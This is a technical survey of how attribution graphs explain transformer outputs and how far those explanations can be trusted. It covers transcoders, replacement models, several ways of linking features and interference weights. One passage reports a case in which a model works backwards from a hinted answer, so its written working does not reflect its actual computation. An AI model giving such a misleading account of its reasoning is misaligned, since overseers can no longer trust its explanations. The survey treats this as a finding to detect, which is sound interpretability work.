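# Faithfulness of feature-level attribution graphs as explanations of transformer outputs

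## What an attribution graph claims and what would make it faithful

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output. Most of its nodes are features, which are patterns of internal activity that a person can usually label with a word or phrase. Its arrows show how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of others. The method in its current form comes from two companion papers by the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

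Attribution graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to work around 2020 that treated networks as compositions of understandable features joined into circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for a single prompt. Someone might use one to find out why a model refused a request, or whether its written reasoning matches what it did. For either purpose, the graph has to be faithful, meaning that it shows the mechanism the model uses. Researchers do not fully agree on what faithfulness requires.

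### From neurons to features

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each attention layer has several heads, which move information between positions. In each head, the QK circuit sets which positions the head draws on, and the OV circuit sets what it copies from them. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many neurons to process the information within one position. At the end, the model turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

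All components share the residual stream, so each can affect every component after it. *MechRL* (2026), a study of automated circuit search, reports roughly 32,000 such connections in GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, even when each attention head and MLP layer is counted as a single component.

The natural unit for a finer description would be the neuron. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. (How bad the mixing is remains in dispute, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as learned features.)

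Researchers got around the mixing by training a second network on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is a feature. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again with only a few features active at a time. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards these networks for accurate reconstruction from few features. It does not reward readable features, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out for sparse autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and noting what they share.

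### What the graph describes

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". If the graph is faithful, the model inferred the state as a step towards finding the capital.

The same graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. So the claim is that a two-step inference and a shortcut ran in parallel, which is how Lindsey and colleagues describe it. They also tested the Texas step by intervening on the model.

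Strictly, though, the graph describes a modified version of the model, not Claude itself. Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by swapping the original's MLP layers for transcoders. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of a varied set of test prompts. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, which freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values for that prompt and adds corrections for the transcoders' errors. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no label and no incoming arrows. With the nonlinear parts frozen or replaced, the total input to each feature is a sum over its incoming arrows.

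The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, but this is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. The match is exact because the error nodes contain everything the transcoders fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. It would be just as exact with a poor dictionary and very large errors.

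Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, in that researchers study a manageable substitute and apply their conclusions to the original based on a similarity they seldom test. The graph correctly describes the substitute but is a hypothesis about the original.

### Readable, sufficient, faithful

Ameisen and colleagues ask three things of a graph, and people often run them together.

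One measure of an attribution graph is its interpretability, meaning whether a person can understand it. This depends on the labels, on how researchers group similar features into supernodes, and on how long and tangled the paths are. Much of this requires judgement, which can be wrong even in easy cases. In work on addition, researchers charted each feature over all sums of two numbers below 100 and found that labels based on ordinary text examples had misled them. They had taken a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5.

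Another criterion for faithfulness is sufficiency, meaning that the features in the graph account for the output, without much of the influence coming from error nodes. In one case where this failed, Claude refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

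The remaining criterion is mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the model uses the mechanism the graph shows. A graph can do well on the other two criteria and still fail this one. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and would then be inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs.

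An explanation can also get the mechanism right but label it badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) separates causal from semantic faithfulness for this reason. For example, an internal variable labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender. An explanation built on that variable may correctly predict the effect of changing it but give the reader an incomplete idea of what it represents.

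The word "faithful" causes some confusion because it is used in different senses. In older work on circuits, and still in *MechRL*, a circuit is faithful if switching off the rest of the model barely changes the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues use the word differently, and in their vocabulary this test is closer to one of sufficiency. Faithfulness also differs from necessity. When several mechanisms contribute in parallel, as with the two routes from Dallas to Austin, the model may keep its answer after one is removed, even though that mechanism was contributing to the original answer.

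### Same predictions or same steps

People call an explanation of a model faithful in two senses. An explanation is faithful in the predictive sense if it correctly predicts how the model behaves when someone intervenes on the model or gives it unfamiliar inputs. To be faithful in the same-steps sense, it must name the intermediate steps that the model goes through.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, later presented at ICML 2026, shows in a small network with a known mechanism that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of single-step ones and still match the network's behaviour. In the online comments, one reader argued that faithfulness is about unfamiliar inputs, and that an unfaithful circuit matters only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions on them. Georg Lange, a co-author, thought this standard too weak.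 Two models might both have learned to multiply any two numbers x and y without error, one by adding x to itself y times and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but their internal circuits would differ, so an accurate explanation of one would be false of the other.

The example shows that outputs alone are not enough, but it is a weaker objection to the predictive reading if predictions must also cover interventions inside the model. To multiply 23 by 14, repeated addition passes through 23, 46, 69 and so on, while the school method produces 92 and 230 and adds them. Changing the running total from 69 to 70 in repeated addition gives 323 instead of 322, but the school method has no such total to change. Someone who assumed the wrong procedure would mispredict the results of such interventions or fail to find the quantity they wanted to change. How much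 the two readings differ therefore depends on which interventions are allowed.

Knowing the steps a model takes matters partly for predicting its outputs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) notes that different sorting algorithms give the same sorted list, and worries that a transcoder whose mechanism differs from the model's may generalise differently outside its training data. Since nobody can test every input, knowing the steps is the best reason to trust predictions on untested ones. Olah also points out that a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, and that two sorting programs forced to agree on their memory contents after every operation would probably be the same program. This requirement limits divergence but doesn't rule it out, and the same note includes a toy transcoder that diverges.

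Evidence also suggests that the steps a network takes leave measurable traces. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list first and two count. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks' internal representations, using a score that is near 1 when the comparison cannot tell two sets of networks apart. Variants of the same procedure scored high, while the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and sorting against counting scored 0.01. The comparison therefore detected differences in the networks' steps that their accuracy did not reveal. However, it can only show whether two networks share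 a procedure, not what that procedure is.

Identifying it may be much harder. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 different sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings of each as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network's internal states, and both scored perfectly. Networks trained on several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, so the problem may be smaller in large models that perform many tasks, but nobody has shown that it disappears. If it doesn't, the standard tests cannot establish that an explanation is faithful under the same-steps reading. Méloux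 and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of requiring only that an explanation support prediction and control, even if it isn't unique.

Madsen and colleagues give the predictive reading a precise form. Their definition makes faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. It has two conditions. Under agreement, the explanation must predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance. For an output token $y$, and in terms of logits,

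$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change that follows when someone carries out the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change computed from the explanation alone. Under validity, the interventions must keep the model in states that its training covered, since otherwise the experiment measures how the model extrapolates.

Attribution graphs have trouble meeting the validity condition, which was written for models trained to be explainable. Ameisen and colleagues often test a graph by setting features to the negative of their original values, but a transcoder feature never takes a negative value on its own.

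Under this definition, calling a graph "faithful" is incomplete without further detail. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which covers the statistics of such tests, gives an example in which one parameter controls how many internal values the experimenter swaps. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the intervention far more severe, so the result certifies a different claim.

Faithfulness tests can contradict one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They studied explanations that score or select parts of the input, which are simpler than graphs. Suppose a text contains two words that would each suffice for the model's verdict. An explanation that names one of them looks good when the experimenter keeps only that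 word, but bad when the experimenter deletes it, because the other word still produces the verdict. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified requirement, and that whoever picks a test has to justify it by how they intend to use the explanation. This seems right for graphs. An engineer who wants to steer a model needs a graph that correctly predicts the effects of the changes they plan to make. An auditor who wants to know whether a model calculates an answer or looks it up needs a graph whose steps match the model's, which correct output predictions don't establish.

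In practice, researchers aim for faithfulness in the same-steps sense but test it in the predictive sense. Ameisen and colleagues ask whether the model uses the mechanism in the graph, and they measure how closely the effects of perturbations match the local replacement model's predictions. The perturbations have to be made in the original model, because those made in the local replacement model agree with the graph by definition. *DifFRACT* (2026) points this out in applying the method to an image generator. Šekrst and Geld add that even a test on the original model partly depends on the substitute, because the experimenter is still manipulating the transcoder's features.

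### Why a partial graph can be enough

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism, from pragmatic interpretability, which serves particular tasks. Attribution graphs fall well short of the ambitious goal. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even for those prompts they describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

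Leaving parts out of an attribution graph is reasonable partly because the full graph is so large. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Much of what researchers leave out of the final diagram is also uninteresting. In an arithmetic prompt, for example, many features indicate only that the text is about numbers. The model needs these features, but they don't affect which number it outputs.

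The better reason is that many questions are narrow. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of a large number, along with a hint that the final answer was 4. The graph showed Claude working backwards from the hint to an intermediate value that would produce it, and suppressing the features involved moved the model away from that value. This was enough to tell whether the written working was honest, even though most of the computation was still unexplained. Madsen and colleagues likewise limit their promises for their own models to specified questions, and do not claim that a person can understand the whole network.

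A partial graph that survives testing can establish that a path exists and matters, but not that nothing else is going on. In a related case without the hint, Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph, but declined to conclude that none had taken place because their method might have missed it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of the whole field.

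### What holds only near the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which closely matches a function near one point but diverges from it farther away. Five locality assumptions restrict the graph to the area around the prompt it was built for.

- Fixed attention: the graph takes the attention patterns on the prompt as given, so it can show what information the heads moved but not why they moved it.
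- A fixed set of active features: the graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, although the absence of a feature that others suppressed may be what decided the output.
- Small changes: the strengths on the arrows describe the model near its actual state, and a strong push on one feature can have effects that they do not predict.
- One prompt: error nodes and attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt, so a mechanism found on one needs fresh evidence on the next.
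- One dictionary: the nodes come from a single trained transcoder, and another of a different size or design may divide the same computation into different features.

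## Choosing how to link features: co-occurrence, gradients or transcoders

A dictionary supplies features, but building a graph also requires a rule for linking them, and the meaning of a link depends on the rule. Some links record only that two features tend to be active on the same tokens, while others are claims that one feature affected another.

| Link | What it takes to compute | What a line asserts |
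|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Activations over many tokens | The two features tend to be active together |
| Similar direction | The trained dictionaries alone | The two features add similar vectors to the residual stream |
| Gradient | Sparse autoencoders, plus forward and backward passes on each prompt | A small change in one feature would change the other, or the output, on this prompt |
| Transcoder | A transcoder for every MLP layer | One feature adds something that the other detects, by a fixed amount per unit of activation |

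Every feature has two vectors, an encoder and a decoder, which explain the differences between these methods. A feature is active when the dot product of its encoder vector with the model's activations passes a threshold. It then contributes its decoder vector.

### Features that are active together

The usual measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI). If $P(i)$ is the fraction of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ the fraction on which $i$ and $j$ are both active, then

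$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

A co-activation graph links two features when a measure of their co-occurrence is high enough. The measure is zero if the features are independent and positive if they appear together more often than expected by chance.

Co-activation graphs often look sensible. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) built them for Geneformer, a transformer that takes the genes active in a cell as tokens. Over about four million token positions, the features fell into 141 modules with recognisable themes such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. Biologists also have experiments that show which genes control which others, so Kendiukhov could check whether the features reflected this control as well as co-occurrence. Silencing a regulatory gene produced a feature response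 specific to its known targets for only 3 of 48 genes. This tests what the model has learned about cells, not whether its features influence one another, but it shows that a co-activation graph can look well organised while reflecting little causal knowledge.

Co-activation has worked well for finding groups of features to test in language models. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, when their activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9 (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*). They then removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, which left separate clusters, including one for China and one for capital cities. Switching off the China cluster and amplifying the Nigeria cluster made the model answer questions about China as if they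 were about Nigeria. Swaps between countries worked 96% of the time on average, but similar swaps between verbs worked only 48%.

The causal evidence here comes from interventions on whole clusters. Deng and colleagues did not cut individual links to test whether one feature drove another. The links themselves are weak evidence because a prompt is short. If "China" appears once in the prompt, any two features active only on that word have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever their relationship.

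The same thing happens with PMI over a large body of text. Suppose the token "Paris" makes up 1,000 of a million tokens, and that one feature for French cities and another for words beginning with P are both active on "Paris" and, for simplicity, on nothing else. Each feature is active with probability 0.001, and so is the pair, so the PMI is $\log_2(0.001/0.000001)$, or about 10, which is a very strong link. Yet if both features respond directly to the token, deleting one doesn't change the other.

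A co-occurrence graph can also miss a real influence. Suppose one feature is active on 1% of tokens and a second would be active on 2%, but the first pushes the second below its threshold whenever they would otherwise coincide. By chance alone they would share about 200 tokens in a million, but the actual count is zero. Their PMI is minus infinity, so a graph that keeps only positive values doesn't link them. Keeping the negative values would not help much, because a feature for French prose and a feature for Python code may also have a count of zero without either suppressing the other. A zero count is even less informative for rare features, since two features that are each active on one token in 100,000 would hardly ever coincide in a million tokens even without suppression.

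It therefore helps to check how far shared tokens explain a grouping before reading more into it. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) grouped 2,048 features of GPT-2 small by the pattern of tokens that occur together around each feature. Grouping by a plain count of each feature's most common tokens separated the token types (letters, digits, symbols) more cleanly, with a purity of 0.854 against 0.760. The comparison somewhat favours the plain count because the type labels come from those same tokens, but any co-occurrence graph should still have to beat this baseline.

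### Features that point in similar directions

Another option is to compare the features' decoder vectors, without using any text. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) take a feature of the residual stream after some layer and look for the most similar feature in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the attention heads, and the output of the MLP. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

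A feature with a close match only in the earlier residual stream probably passed through the layer unchanged. If it also has a match in the MLP or attention output, the layer probably processed it. A match in the MLP or attention output alone suggests that the layer created the feature. If there is no good match anywhere, the method can't explain the feature. Laptev and colleagues repeat this comparison layer by layer to build a "flow graph", which traces a feature back through the model.

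They also tested whether these links were causal in Gemma 2 2B by removing the matched predecessor and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched it off much more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so a close match is evidence of a causal link.

Linking features by decoder cosine similarity misses many strong effects. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied one layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They examined triples consisting of a feature in the residual stream before the MLP, a feature of the MLP's output, and a feature of the residual stream afterwards. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the later residual-stream feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate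 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of those, the later feature's similarity to both of the others was below 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have missed them. A cut-off of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%.

Still, 70.2% of triples had a strong effect when the MLP feature and the later feature had a similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. Similarity links are thus fairly trustworthy but very incomplete, at least in this layer. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, they missed a smaller share of the strong effects (53.6% fell below the 0.7 cut-off), but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples there.

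Some loss is expected because the method compares two decoder vectors, whose similarity shows only that the features contribute similar things. Whether one feature activates another depends on the first feature's decoder vector, which determines what it contributes, and the second's encoder vector, which determines what it detects. Similarity also ignores whether the features are ever active on the same token. And two features that each have little similarity to a third can still activate it when their contributions add up.

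### Gradients between autoencoder features

The direct way to find out whether a feature matters on a particular prompt is to change the feature and rerun the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built their graphs using an approximation of this method that takes less compute, and much of the later work on feature graphs developed from theirs.

Their main example is the agreement of subject and verb. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature is how much $m$ changes when someone runs the model on "The teacher" but sets that one feature to the value it has on "The teachers":

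$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt "The teacher", $a$ is the feature's activation, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on the other prompt. When there is no second prompt, Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero instead.

An exact answer requires a separate run for every feature, and there are tens of thousands of features in each dictionary. The first-order estimate replaces the experiment with a slope:

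$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the features at once. It is accurate when $m$ is close to linear between the two values, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with a feature's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the feature's activation is 3, the slope there is zero, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is zero, but removing it would lower $m$ by 1.

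Marks and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced points between the two values, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, four of the ten points lie on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2, much closer to the true effect. In Pythia-70M, a small model they tested, the simple estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, and averaging largely fixed this.

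They keep every feature whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, estimate the edges between features in a similar way, and call the resulting graph a sparse feature circuit. The graph also includes the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes.

To score a circuit $C$, they hold everything outside it at its average value and measure how much of the performance survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

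where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node held at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs like the whole model. (This is the older sense of faithfulness, closer to sufficiency.) For completeness, Marks and colleagues compute the same score for everything *except* the circuit. A score near 0 is good there, since it means that the rest of the model cannot do the task alone.

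By this measure, features did far better than neurons. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few features destroyed the performance, but it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to do the same. The comparison slightly overstates the features' advantage, because each error node can carry much information that no feature captures. Deleting the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

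For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. The resulting 86-node circuit is easy to interpret: some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb, while others carry that information past the end of the relative clause. But its faithfulness was 0.21, which means that about four-fifths of the performance depends on nodes outside the circuit.

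Hanna and Mueller (2024) got similar results in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, using sentences whose openings suggest the wrong reading, such as "After the politician signed the bill was...". They labelled two circuits in Pythia-70M by hand. The circuit with 155 features scored 0.20, and the one with 65 scored 3.48. A score well above 1 means the circuit exaggerates the model's preference, probably because it leaves out features that counteract it. Scores close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than 1,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

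Low scores like these do not show that the labelled features are wrong, and Hanna and Mueller do not claim to have found the full mechanism. They wanted to know whether the model represents both readings of an ambiguous sentence at once, which only required finding influential features for each reading.

An incomplete circuit can also be good enough to guide edits to a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it largely learned gender. A person then inspected its circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for the group classified least accurately (such as male nurses) rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

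### Why transcoders make the links linear

Gradient links between autoencoder features hold for only one input at a time, and better estimates would not remove this limitation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, on some prompt, helps activate a feature after the next MLP layer. We cannot tell from this whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether a Polish surname could appear without activating it.

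The strength of the link varies with context because the MLP neurons between the two features switch on and off. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(s + c - 1)$, where $s$ is the strength of the surname feature, $c$ is the strength of some feature of the context, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $c$ is 1, any increase in $s$ raises the neuron's output by the same amount, so the link has a strength of 1. If $c$ is 0 and $s$ is 0.5, the neuron is off and the link has a strength of 0. An autoencoder feature typically depends on many neurons, each with its own switching point, and the strength of the link changes with all of them.

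A transcoder gets round this because its features replace the whole MLP layer, from input to output, so no neurons remain between one feature and the next. An earlier feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, and a later one takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is therefore

$$z_i \, (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j),$$

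where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder vector and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder vector of feature $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. Doubling it doubles the contribution.

The nonlinearity has not gone away, but it now sits inside each feature, in the threshold that its total input has to pass. In the surname example, a transcoder could learn one feature in place of the neuron, with fixed links from the surname feature and the context feature. Without the context, the surname would contribute exactly as much as before, but the total would fall short of the threshold. (As in the local replacement model, the links are strictly linear only with attention and normalisation frozen.)

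With fixed links, researchers can learn about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one GPT-2 small feature by the model's vector for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Transcoder features seem to be no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. Transcoders were also at least as good at balancing sparsity against accuracy, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. There is therefore a strong case for using transcoders to draw graphs.

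Transcoders risk giving a false explanation, because they model a computation and can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model's. An autoencoder models only a representation, so if its features are readable and add up to the right activations, they legitimately describe what the activations contain, even if they are an awkward basis for describing the computation. Olah writes that researchers, himself included, underestimated how radical the change from autoencoders to transcoders was when they made it in 2024.

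Olah shows how easily a transcoder can go wrong with a toy model that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. He trained a transcoder on this model, using data in which 5% of the examples were the same input, with its first three values equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a feature that activated on that input and produced the whole answer. The model has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because training penalised using many features at a time, and one feature for the memorised answer incurred a smaller penalty than three for the separate calculations. A graph built from this transcoder would wrongly show the model recalling the answer instead of calculating it.

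### Large weights that do nothing

Ameisen and colleagues call the product $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$ a virtual weight. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can be computed for every pair of features to give a wiring diagram of the whole model. But when they listed the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

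They attribute this to interference, which follows from superposition. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some must overlap. For example, five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, and each has a dot product of 0.31 with its neighbours. Five unrelated features stored this way would all appear linked. With millions of features in one residual stream, some accidental links will be large.

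A link has no effect if its two features are never active together. To find out how common such links are, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the transcoder for their 18-layer research model, computed the virtual weights of all their connections, and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Most weights were tiny, and most of those joined features that were never active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, did too. The sample might have missed rare texts in which these features are active together, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

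*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), from the same group at Anthropic, later provided direct evidence. It studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to test against its training data. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It can persist because other contributions outweigh it.

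A weight's size was generally a poor guide to its usefulness, since there were useful and harmful weights at every magnitude. It worked better to rank weights by an estimate of how much each one alters the model's output probabilities. Deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with the trained model's loss of about 3.3. The remaining weights were still far too dense to read, because expanding the model into virtual weights had multiplied the number of weights by about a hundred.

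The cheaper remedy is to filter by co-occurrence. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how active the source feature $i$ is when the target feature $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the two features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. If the features are never active together, $a_j a_i$ is always zero and so is the score. Applying the score to the game feature removed many of the unrelated connections, and the remaining list made much more sense.

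The same multiplication also removes real inhibition. Suppose a source feature has a weight of −5 to its target and shuts the target off whenever the source is active. The product of their activations is zero on every token, so the link scores zero, just like an accidental weight of +5 between two features that never activate together. Co-occurrence therefore can't be used to tell whether the link is what keeps the features from activating together. Ameisen and colleagues note that a strong negative weight may itself prevent co-activation, which is why they draw their conclusion about interference from the positive weights.

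A co-occurrence filter can discard important weights. The tiny model in the Transformer Circuits Thread study has a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code. Attention gives it similar input on line breaks and other white space, but strong negative weights from the other white-space tokens restrict it to line breaks. Because the feature is weak or inactive on those tokens, a co-occurrence filter would shrink or delete the weights that best explain when it is active.

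Filtering can also promote weak links. A weight of 0.01 from a feature that is always active alongside its target gets the same score as a weight of 1 from an equally strong feature that accompanies the target 1% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with high scores, so the method partly reverts to ranking links by co-occurrence, with the weaknesses already described.

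An attribution graph avoids most of the interference because it covers only the features active on one prompt, so weights to or from inactive features don't appear. Inhibition shows up as a negative arrow only if the inhibited feature stays active.

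## Building the graph for one prompt

Building an attribution graph requires a transcoder trained for the model. Training one can take hundreds or thousands of hours of computing time, but anyone who has the transcoder can then build a graph for a short prompt on a single graphics processor (GPU). The steps below follow the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, which the public tools have adopted.

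### Training the transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has its own set of features for each layer of the model. To work out how active they are, it multiplies the residual stream at that layer by an encoder matrix:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature. JumpReLU keeps any value above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active on a given token.

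The CLT then predicts the output of every MLP layer:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Each feature has one decoder vector for its own layer and one for each later layer. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the vectors through which the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. For example, the prediction for layer 5 is the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1 to 5. In a per-layer transcoder, only layer 5's features would contribute.

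Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the predicted outputs and the MLP layers' actual outputs $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, summed over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2.$$

The sparsity penalty discourages the use of many features at once:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

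$N$ is the number of features per layer, $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. The norm $\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. Without this norm, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the CLT's activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate.

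Because tanh never exceeds 1, the penalty is close to a count of the active features. If $c$ and the norm are both 1, a single feature with an activation of 4 adds about 1.0 to the sum, while four features with activations of 1 together add about 3.0. Neither loss penalizes features for computing the output differently from the neurons, and the features in Olah's toy transcoder did compute it differently.

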